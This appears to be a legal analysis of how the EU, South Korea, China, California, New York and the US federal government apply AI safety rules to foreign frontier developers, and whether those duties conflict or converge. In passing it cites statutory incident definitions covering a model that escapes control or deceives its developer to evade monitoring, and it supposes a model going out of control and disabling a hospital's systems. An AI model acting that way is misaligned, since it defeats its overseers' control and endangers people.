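# Extraterritorial AI Safety Law and the Risk of Conflicting Obligations for Frontier Developers

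## How a country's law reaches conduct abroad, and when duties conflict

Extraterritorial law applies to persons or conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. Governments have long applied competition, securities and data protection law this way, and they now do the same with AI safety law. The new statutes apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are few, and most are in the United States and China, but they sell in many countries, so a single developer can owe duties to several governments at once.

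A company trains a model in California and sells access to it in Paris and Seoul. Someone in a fourth country, where the company has no office, uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. Whose safety law governed the tests the company should have run before release?

California has a claim because the company and the training run are both there. It might have one even if they were elsewhere, since several Californian AI laws depend on where the user is, not where the company is registered, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). France has a claim through the EU AI Act, which covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). South Korea has its AI Basic Act in force, which is Asia-Pacific's first binding comprehensive AI law according to BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*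 (2026). The fourth country, where the damage occurred, may have the weakest law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 97 provisions in rules for particular sectors. Only four of them dealt with evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four was enforceable. The enforceable sectoral rules applied to AI systems already in use inside supervised organisations, such as banks.

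So the usual answer to "whose law?" is "several", and international law does little to cut the number down.

### Prescribing, adjudicating, enforcing

"Jurisdiction" covers three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law apply to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply law in a particular case, through courts or administrative tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Ryngaert (2021) takes these definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of US foreign relations law, and notes that different rules govern each power.

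In the example, the EU prescribes when it requires the Californian company to test its models. It adjudicates when the European Commission finds that the company broke that duty, and it enforces when it collects a fine or takes the model off the European market. The power to prescribe often reaches further than the power to enforce. A legislature can write a rule for the whole world, but a state may not enforce it on another state's territory without that state's consent. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, set out this limit on enforcement in a 2006 paper. EU inspectors therefore cannot enter a data centre in California without US consent, but the EU can act on what the company owns or earns in Europe.

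To prescribe lawfully, a state needs some link with what it regulates. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the 1987 predecessor of the 2018 summary, lists the usual ones:

- **Territory.** A state regulates what happens inside its borders, as California does when it sets rules for a training run in a Californian data centre.
- **Nationality.** A state regulates its own people and companies wherever they are. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that a federal law against employment discrimination stopped at the border, and Congress promptly extended it to US citizens working abroad for American companies. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2023) adds that Congress made an exception for discrimination that the law of the workplace's country requires.
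- **Effects.** A state regulates conduct abroad because of its consequences at home. Competition authorities prosecute a cartel whose members met in another country if the agreement raised domestic prices.

AI safety laws rest on a mixture of jurisdictional grounds. According to the International Law Commission's paper, the territorial principle requires some element of the conduct to occur in the regulating state, while the effects doctrine does not. Selling a model to customers in Paris is partly conduct in France, so a lawyer can defend a rule about it as territorial. European conduct is harder to find when a company sells nothing in Europe and someone there merely uses its system's output. The AI Act still covers the company if it intends that use, and the Act's preamble, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), gives preventing circumvention as a reason.

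The required strength of the link between a country and the conduct it regulates is unsettled. The Restatement (Fourth) asks for a "genuine connection", and Ryngaert regrets that its drafters did not define the phrase further. Ryngaert doubts, for example, that clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account connects the United States closely enough to the conduct. The same doubt arises over whether a model's being available to anyone over the internet gives a country enough of a connection to regulate it.

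### The *Lotus* judgment

The leading case on how far a state may extend its laws beyond its territory arose from a collision on the high seas. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck and sank the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt*, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

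France argued that Turkey could prosecute only if a rule of international law allowed it, and Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the Court found for Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Within its own territory, however, a state may apply its laws to acts abroad, and international law leaves it "a wide measure of discretion" limited only by specific prohibitions. The Court found no prohibition that barred Turkey's prosecution. It also treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, so that the offence had taken effect in Turkey, and concluded that both states could try the case.

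Lawyers have disputed that "wide measure of discretion" ever since. The judges divided equally and the President's casting vote decided the case. One dissenter, Moore, objected only to the link between the proceedings and one article of the Turkish penal code, so the general principle had more support than the vote suggests. Loder, a former president of the Court, objected that the majority's view allowed states to do anything that treaty or custom did not prohibit. He thought a state could not punish a foreigner for an act abroad merely because the foreigner later entered its territory, unless an accepted exception applied.

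The facts of the *Lotus* case did not require so broad a principle either, since the damage had happened on a Turkish ship. International Court of Justice judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal noted this in a joint separate opinion in 2002. They called the passage "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations" and said other tendencies had significantly overtaken the era it came from. The requirement of a genuine connection is one sign of that change, because the regulating state must again show a link. Pellet put the complaint in the title of an essay on sovereignty in the Court's case law, *Lotus que de sottises on profère en ton nom!* (Lotus, what nonsense people utter in your name!).

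The disagreement over how to read *Lotus* has limited importance for AI, because a developer that sells in Paris and Seoul has a link with both places on either reading. Higgins and colleagues also observed that the United States and, with qualifications, the European Union had embraced effects jurisdiction. The harder consequence of *Lotus* is that two states may regulate the same act, and general international law doesn't establish whose rules take priority. States that want a different arrangement have to agree on one. They did so for ship collisions in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which allows only the ship's flag state and the accused's own state to prosecute. No comparable treaty divides up the regulation of AI models.

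### When duties conflict

Two countries' laws can both bind a developer, but a true conflict exists only when obeying one means breaking the other. For example, country A might require developers to publish a report on any serious safety incident within three days, and country B might forbid them to publish anything about such an incident for thirty days while its security service investigates. If an incident falls under both laws, the developer cannot comply with both.

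Cumulative duties differ, but a developer can meet them all with extra work and expense. For example, country A might require a report to its regulator within three days, on its own form, while country B requires one within fifteen days, on another form and with an outside auditor's signature. The developer can obey both laws by writing two reports and paying the auditor.

Sometimes laws differ only in strictness. If A and B require the same report, A within three days and B within fifteen, a developer can comply with both by sending the report to each within three days, because B allows a later report but does not require one. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hartford Fire* (1993), where it found no true conflict because British law allowed, but did not require, what American antitrust law forbade.

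Writers on AI regulation use the word "conflict" more loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls "a clash of jurisdictions" the biggest challenge for regulatory interoperability, but the harm it describes is higher compliance costs for companies outside the EU. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* raises the concern that start-ups lack the capital to "satisfy conflicting regulations simultaneously". If a richer firm could satisfy these regulations simultaneously, they are cumulative rather than conflicting.

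The cost can still be heavy. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) divides it into the expense of finding out what each law requires, the expense of adapting the product to each market, and the loss of whatever users gain from a single worldwide service. A developer can accept these costs if the market is worth it. In a true conflict, however much it spends, it has to break one of the laws, win an exemption or leave one of the countries.

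Comity, the restraint that courts and agencies show out of respect for another state's laws and interests, can keep overlapping laws from conflicting. For instance, a French authority might refrain from acting on an incident that a Californian regulator was already investigating. It is doubtful whether states have a legal duty to show each other this restraint. The Restatement (Third) treated a ban on unreasonable regulation as international law, but the Restatement (Fourth) reduced it to a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states have followed such a rule for it to count as binding custom, but would still derive a duty of reasonableness from general principles such as non-intervention.

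A blocking statute forbids or penalises compliance with a foreign law, or bars its enforcement. Since 1996, for example, the EU has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Such a statute can turn cumulative duties into a true conflict. If B made it an offence to send A's regulator any safety report, a developer that had been filing two reports without trouble would have to choose which law to obey.

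### Why antitrust and securities law, and where AI may differ

AI safety law is too new to show how such conflicts usually end, so lawyers look to older fields. They usually choose antitrust and securities law, which share the features that cause these conflicts. Conduct in one country has effects in another, as when a price-fixing agreement in Zurich raises prices in Chicago, or a false statement by a company in Sydney misleads investors in New York. The firms that matter are few and large, and they hold assets in many countries, which each country's regulator can act against. Several states also regulate at once. The United States, the European Union and China all apply their competition laws on the basis of effects, according to Transnational Litigation Blog.

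Lancieri and colleagues use antitrust as a main example of how a local law becomes extraterritorial. As international cartels grew, American and European authorities extended their laws to conduct abroad. The resulting conflicts, especially in merger review, became expensive enough that governments set up bodies such as the International Competition Network to coordinate.

AI may not follow the same course. When several authorities review a merger, each can require the companies to sell particular assets in its own country and leave the rest of the deal alone. A frontier model is harder to divide because one model serves all markets. Its developer can withhold it from a country, as Apple and Meta did in Europe with some of their models, or filter its answers by location. But a duty about how the developer trains the model or secures its weights affects the model that users in every country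 share. This gives a strict regulator unusual leverage, and it means a developer cannot satisfy two governments that want incompatible things from the same training run.

AI may also cause a different kind of harm from a cartel. A cartel's victims overpay, and a court can estimate by how much and order compensation. Someone who used a model to spread a pathogen or shut down a power grid could cause physical damage in countries where the model's developer had never sold anything. Nearly every state could then claim jurisdiction based on the effects, and compensation afterwards would be a poor substitute for prevention.

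Governments also treat AI as a security asset, which they seldom did with reinsurance or consumer goods. Lancieri and colleagues expect a fragmented system largely because governments will be less willing to give up control for the sake of a larger market as AI regulation becomes more a matter of national security. This difference weakens the comparison most for how governments settle their disputes. It matters less for how judges decide a statute's reach, since judges in AI cases will start from the same doctrines.

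### Three predictions and five questions

There are three competing predictions about how these laws will develop. The first is convergence, in which the laws come to share common safety standards, either because governments agree on them or because developers find it cheapest to apply the strictest rules worldwide. The spread of EU rules beyond the EU in this way is called the Brussels effect. The second is fragmentation, in which legal regimes are separate and incompatible, and developers offer different products in different blocs and avoid some markets. The third is neutralisation, in which governments respond to one another's laws with blocking statutes and other counter-measures until those laws have no practical force abroad.

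The predictions part on five questions:

1. **Do courts restrain their own state's law?** If judges read statutes narrowly, many overlaps disappear before governments quarrel over them. Neutralisation is likelier where judges do not.
2. **How do clashes between governments end?** Convergence needs settlements that last, and neutralisation needs retaliation that lasts.
3. **Do the duties really contradict one another?** Convergence can survive any number of cumulative duties. True conflicts would favour fragmentation.
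4. **Can one set of safety practices serve every market?** If it can, developers have a reason to adopt it even where no treaty obliges them. If it cannot, regimes may drift apart without any formal contradiction between them.
5. **Can a regulator make a foreign developer obey?** A law that its own government cannot enforce abroad is easy to neutralise, unless the developer needs that government's market.

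## The AI safety laws that reach foreign developers

The EU, South Korea, China, California and New York each have rules that apply to general-purpose AI developers based elsewhere. The rules differ in what makes a developer subject to them and in how large a model has to be, but they differ most in their penalties. A failure that could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars in the EU might cost it $20,000 in South Korea. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments and is trying to displace the state laws.

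### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are established. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Supplying a model commercially counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can avoid being covered by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider instead.

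A second clause of Article 2 covers foreign companies "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It applies to AI systems (finished products such as chatbots or hiring tools) and does not mention models. Use of a frontier model's output in Europe therefore does not trigger the safety duties for frontier models unless the model itself is put on the European market.

Under the EU AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 also requires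 the provider to test the model (including adversarially), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing the model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers requests from the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and inform the Office. The Commission therefore has someone in the EU to deal with, even when the developer has no office there.

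A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with Article 55. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a safety and security framework, give the AI Office a report on each model before its release, and report incidents by fixed deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. A developer that does not sign must show that it has another adequate way to comply.

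The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed some other parts of the Act, but not these duties or their enforcement. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the fine for breaking the rules on models, refusing to provide documents or blocking an evaluation.

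### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act has the broadest reach of the five. It covers "acts conducted abroad that affect the domestic market or users", in the translation quoted by FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, so a developer need not sell anything in the country to be covered. If a Korean start-up downloads an American company's openly published model and builds a service on it, the American company has arguably affected Korean users. The clause sets no minimum size of effect.

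The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* sorts the Act's duties into three tracks: transparency about generative and "high-impact" AI, safety of frontier models, and wider governance of high-impact systems used in sensitive fields. The transparency track requires telling users in advance that a service uses AI and labelling what it generates. On the frontier track, a developer may have to run a risk management plan and user protection measures across the system's life cycle and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Act leaves the compute threshold to an Enforcement Decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds criteria for how advanced and how risky the system is.

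A foreign company without a Korean office must name a domestic agent if it reaches any of three thresholds listed by the US International Trade Administration: total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or a million average daily users in Korea. It must also name one if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.

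The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to FairNow, a developer can be fined for failing to name an agent, breaking the transparency rules for generative AI, or failing to comply with regulators. Neglecting the frontier safety duties is not on that list, so the ministry could fine a developer for it only after ordering the developer to comply and being disobeyed. The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation" and has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

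### China's generative AI rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They cover companies that serve this public from abroad, as the law firm CMS explains, but not companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. If a foreign provider breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against its service, which in practice means blocking it.

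The Measures contain no compute threshold. A provider must train on data from "legitimate sources" and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, according to Covington's *A Practitioner’s Guide to China’s New Generative AI Reg* (2023). It must also cooperate with inspections, including by explaining the source and size of its training data. If the service can shape public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The Measures refer to existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties and allow regulators to suspend a service.

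Most of these duties concern content and data, and few address the catastrophic risks that the American state laws cover. But they can apply to the same model as those laws, and they can require a developer to give a foreign government access to its training data.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, is foreign law to a developer in Hangzhou, Paris or London. It contains no clause on territory and applies to any "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

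The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

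With each new frontier model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

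New York substantially amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. In a memorandum issued at the signing, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to change them. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the Act with California's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

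The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of SB 53 word for word, including the 10^26 definition. It differs in several ways that matter to a foreign company:

- **Reach.** It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".
- **Reporting.** A developer has 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when it determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so.
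- **Registration.** A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and paid a share of the regulator's costs. Failure to file costs $1,000 a day.
- **Penalties.** The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so developers' duties may grow without new legislation.

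### Sale, use and effects

Only South Korea's law explicitly bases its reach on effects within the country. The EU's rules for models apply to those supplied to its market, China's rules to services provided to its public, and New York's to models developed, deployed or operated in the state. California's statute does not state a basis for its reach, but several of the developers it was written for have their headquarters in the state, which gives California a territorial claim over them.

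A developer can avoid a rule based on supply by withholding its model from the country, though it then loses that market. Withholding the model does not reliably avoid a rule based on effects, because other people may bring the model or its consequences into the country. A rule based on supply is also easier to defend as territorial, while one based only on effects is open to the objection that the state lacks a genuine connection to the conduct.

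But a law triggered by activity within a territory can impose duties on conduct far outside it. A developer that puts a model on sale in Paris must meet the EU's requirements for testing the model and securing its weights, even if it does all of that work in California. A government that objects would have to challenge the requirements themselves, since the sale is plainly within EU jurisdiction.

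American states face a further limit, because the US Constitution restricts a state's power to regulate commerce beyond its borders. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's ban on the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all of those pigs lived in other states, and producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. All nine justices of the Supreme Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it has practical effects in other states. States still may not discriminate against outsiders, and the Court distinguished an older case in which Illinois had directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state.

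New York's Act looks fairly safe under this ruling, because deploying a model there is like selling pork in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also suggests that the law's limited scope may help it survive a challenge. SB 53 is more vulnerable because, read literally, it would cover a London company that trained a large model but never offered it to any Californian. But since 1916, California's courts have presumed that the state's laws do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intends it, so a court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading SB 53 narrowly.

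A foreign developer could also argue that SB 53 intrudes on foreign relations, where states have less room to legislate. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court set aside a California law that made insurers disclose policies their affiliates had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era. The law interfered with the president's agreements with European governments on settling claims under those policies. A presidential agreement with another government on AI safety might displace part of SB 53 in the same way.

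### The US federal government

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order cannot repeal those laws, so an agency that wants to stop SB 53 has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it. *Ross* has made the constitutional argument harder. Congress could override state laws by statute, and the order called for a legislative proposal to do that. Drafts followed in 2026, but they have no legal force. Hochul signed New York's amendments three months after the order.

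SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's rule, if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. New York's Act has a similar reporting clause. These clauses are a form of substituted compliance, but they cover only federal rules, so a developer that has reported an incident to the EU must still report it to California and New York.

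The administration's safety policy is voluntary. When it presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

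The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the independent assessment arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

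All six signatories are American, so the Accord does not cover models from developers in Hangzhou or Paris. It may still matter abroad, because a European regulator could use an audit that satisfied the White House as evidence, or the US government could cite it to argue that American companies need no foreign supervision.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a separate framework for early government access is formally voluntary but not voluntary in practice. An executive order of June 2026 called for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial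 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had refused to release information on how the framework works. A developer planning a worldwide launch therefore cannot look up the American rule most likely to delay it.

### One model, released everywhere

Suppose a company in San Francisco had revenue of $10 billion last year. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and will release it worldwide on 1 February 2027, through a website and a paid API. It has no office in Korea, it has signed the EU Code of Practice, and its model meets the Korean Decree's other criteria.

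| Rules | Before release | At release | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; appoint an EU representative; test the model, reduce systemic risks and secure the weights; send the AI Office a model report | Publish a summary of the training content; give technical information to companies that build on the model | Report to the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
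| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Name a domestic agent; assess and reduce risks, and report the results to the ministry | Tell users that the service uses AI; label its output | Follow its own incident plan; the Act sets no reporting deadline |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a transparency report | Report within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
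| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and comply with it; file a disclosure statement and pay the regulator's charge | Publish a transparency report | Report within 72 hours, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| China's Interim Measures, if the company serves the mainland public | Pass a security assessment and file the algorithm, if the service can shape opinion | Label generated images and video | Remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the regulator |
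| US federal (voluntary) | Offer the government early access; have an outside auditor in place, if the company signed the Accord | No published requirement | No published requirement |

The most the company could pay for a single breach is about $300 million in the EU, $1 million in California, $1 million in New York for a first violation, and $20,000 in South Korea.

Three weeks after the release, someone uses the model to break into the computers of a hospital in Brazil, and a patient dies. Under the EU Code, the company has ten days to report the death, or two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. In California and New York, it may have nothing to report. Those states define a critical safety incident to include theft of the weights or loss of control when either causes death or injury, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring,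 and harm from a catastrophic risk. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and the model did what its user wanted, so there was no loss of control.

If instead the model had gone out of control and disabled the hospital's systems on its own, a single death would be enough to require the company to report the incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Neither state's definition requires the harm to occur in the state, or even in the United States.

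### Which models fall below the thresholds

Everything in the Californian and New York rows, and the frontier safety duties in the Korean row, applies only if training the model took at least 10^26 operations. Many leading models fall below that threshold, including most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, as Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these Claude models set new performance records.

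Whether the state laws cover those models depends on what the figure includes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both count reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so a figure for the main run alone would not be enough to tell. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes this later training. If so, most of the company's 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California's law, and will not be under New York's. Anthropic would not have to produce transparency reports for them or report incidents involving them.

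Anthropic itself is probably still a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. Kaplan said only "most", so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same forum post, guesses that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the framework and the quarterly summaries would still be compulsory, but only for those models.

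When a developer modifies an earlier model, both statutes count the computing that went into that model toward the total. A company that trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later continues its training with another 5 × 10^25 therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and neither definition expressly adds the large model's computing to the total. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the legislature dropped them from the final version.

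The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and more kinds of computing count toward it. The Act's preamble includes computing used to generate synthetic training data, which the American definitions do not mention. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations therefore counts as posing systemic risk in Europe but falls outside both state laws and South Korea's frontier track. Some of Anthropic's models may be below even 10^25, since Kaplan wrote that many used "considerably less" than 10^26. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can still designate such a model using criteria that include its number of users, scalability and access to tools. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

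Training compute is a stand-in for capability, and it is becoming a worse one. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models performed almost identically at the end of their main training run, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index because of what the company did afterwards. As methods improve, a fixed threshold of 10^26 will miss more of the models that the state legislatures meant to cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. New York's regulator will make its first recommendations in 2028. Changing the threshold in either state would require a new statute.

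## The case that national AI laws will converge

Convergence could come through the market, as developers apply the strictest rules worldwide, or through agreement between governments. Either could happen without the other, although a company that already obeys a strict rule has a reason to lobby for the same rule to bind its competitors.

### Five conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. The usual example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a survey in which 58% of popular websites offered American users both the European right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, although no federal law gave Americans those rights.

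Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, regulated targets that cannot move away, and products that a company cannot tailor to each market.

The market has to be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more in 2022. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, objects to the Act's burden on American firms on the grounds that they are the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to the EU, which also means they have a lot to lose by leaving. Smaller countries cannot count on companies staying. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that Britain lacks the EU's "market-shaping power", even though it is home to Google DeepMind.

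The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The EU has the AI Office, a detailed Code of Practice and, since August 2026, the power to fine. Its willingness to fine American companies is less certain. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

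The rules must be stricter than other countries' on at least some points, or companies would already be complying with them. The EU's duties for frontier models start at a tenth of California's compute threshold. The EU also requires developers to reduce systemic risks, whereas California mainly requires them to publish a plan and follow it.

The fourth condition is that the rules target consumers rather than capital, which can move abroad more easily. Traders can avoid a country's tax on share trading by trading elsewhere, but a developer cannot take its European customers abroad. Nor can it escape the EU AI Act by moving its headquarters or data centres, because the Act covers models supplied in the EU wherever the developer is based. Siegmann and Anderljung think European consumers are unlikely to move their use of AI outside the EU. They expect suppliers to respond more slowly, perhaps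 by releasing products later in Europe or investing less there.

### Can a developer divide a frontier model by market?

The fifth condition is the most contested for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung restate it as a comparison of profits outside the EU. Leaving aside small differences in paperwork costs, a company sells its EU-compliant version everywhere if

R₁ − C₁ > R₂ − C₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue the compliant version earns outside the EU, and C₁ is the running cost of keeping it compliant there. R₂ and C₂ are the same quantities for a separate version that ignores EU rules. F is the fixed cost of making that separate version meet other countries' laws, and D is the cost of developing and maintaining two versions instead of one.

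Suppose EU rules lead a developer to keep some dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and the developer loses $60 million a year in sales outside Europe because the model is less useful to drug companies. If the running costs are equal and F is negligible, the developer will still sell one version as long as adding a second would cost more than $60 million a year. A second version probably would cost more than that, because the two would have to be trained separately from an early stage, and the developer would pay for much of the training twice.

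The comparison comes out differently for a report to the AI Office, where D is close to zero because preparing one set of documents for Brussels and a thinner set for everyone else costs almost nothing. Christoph (2026), also summarised in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argues that most AI compliance is similarly cheap to vary by country. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, and running a weaker system for other countries would have cost extra. Under the AI Act, however, they can keep the same model in every market and vary the documents. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) thinks the exception already applies, because the safety measures in the EU Code concern the model and not the products built on it.

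Which of them is right depends on the duty. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so securing the copy in Frankfurt achieves little if the copy in Virginia is easy to steal. The results of tests for dangerous capabilities also apply everywhere, because every customer uses the same model. But a developer can switch off a filter on dangerous requests for users outside Europe, or release a model elsewhere before finishing the work the EU requires. The market is therefore more likely to spread the EU's rules on security and testing than its rules on filters, paperwork or timing.

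### The 2022 forecast

Two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the Commission's 2021 draft. For each part, they predicted whether companies would apply it outside the EU (a de facto effect) and, separately, whether other governments would copy it (a de jure effect).

| Part of the 2021 draft | Forecast: would companies apply it abroad? | Forecast: would governments copy it? |
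|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative systems | Perhaps, if it forced basic changes to recommendation algorithms | Unclear |
| Bans on social scoring and on live biometric identification by police | Probably not, since they apply mainly to governments | Unclear |
| High-risk: medical devices, toys, machinery | Likely, where the requirements are new | Possibly, for all high-risk rules; this could be the Act's most important effect |
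| High-risk: hiring and managing workers | Plausible | As above |
| High-risk: remote biometric systems and legal technology | Perhaps, if EU rules became the gold standard | As above |
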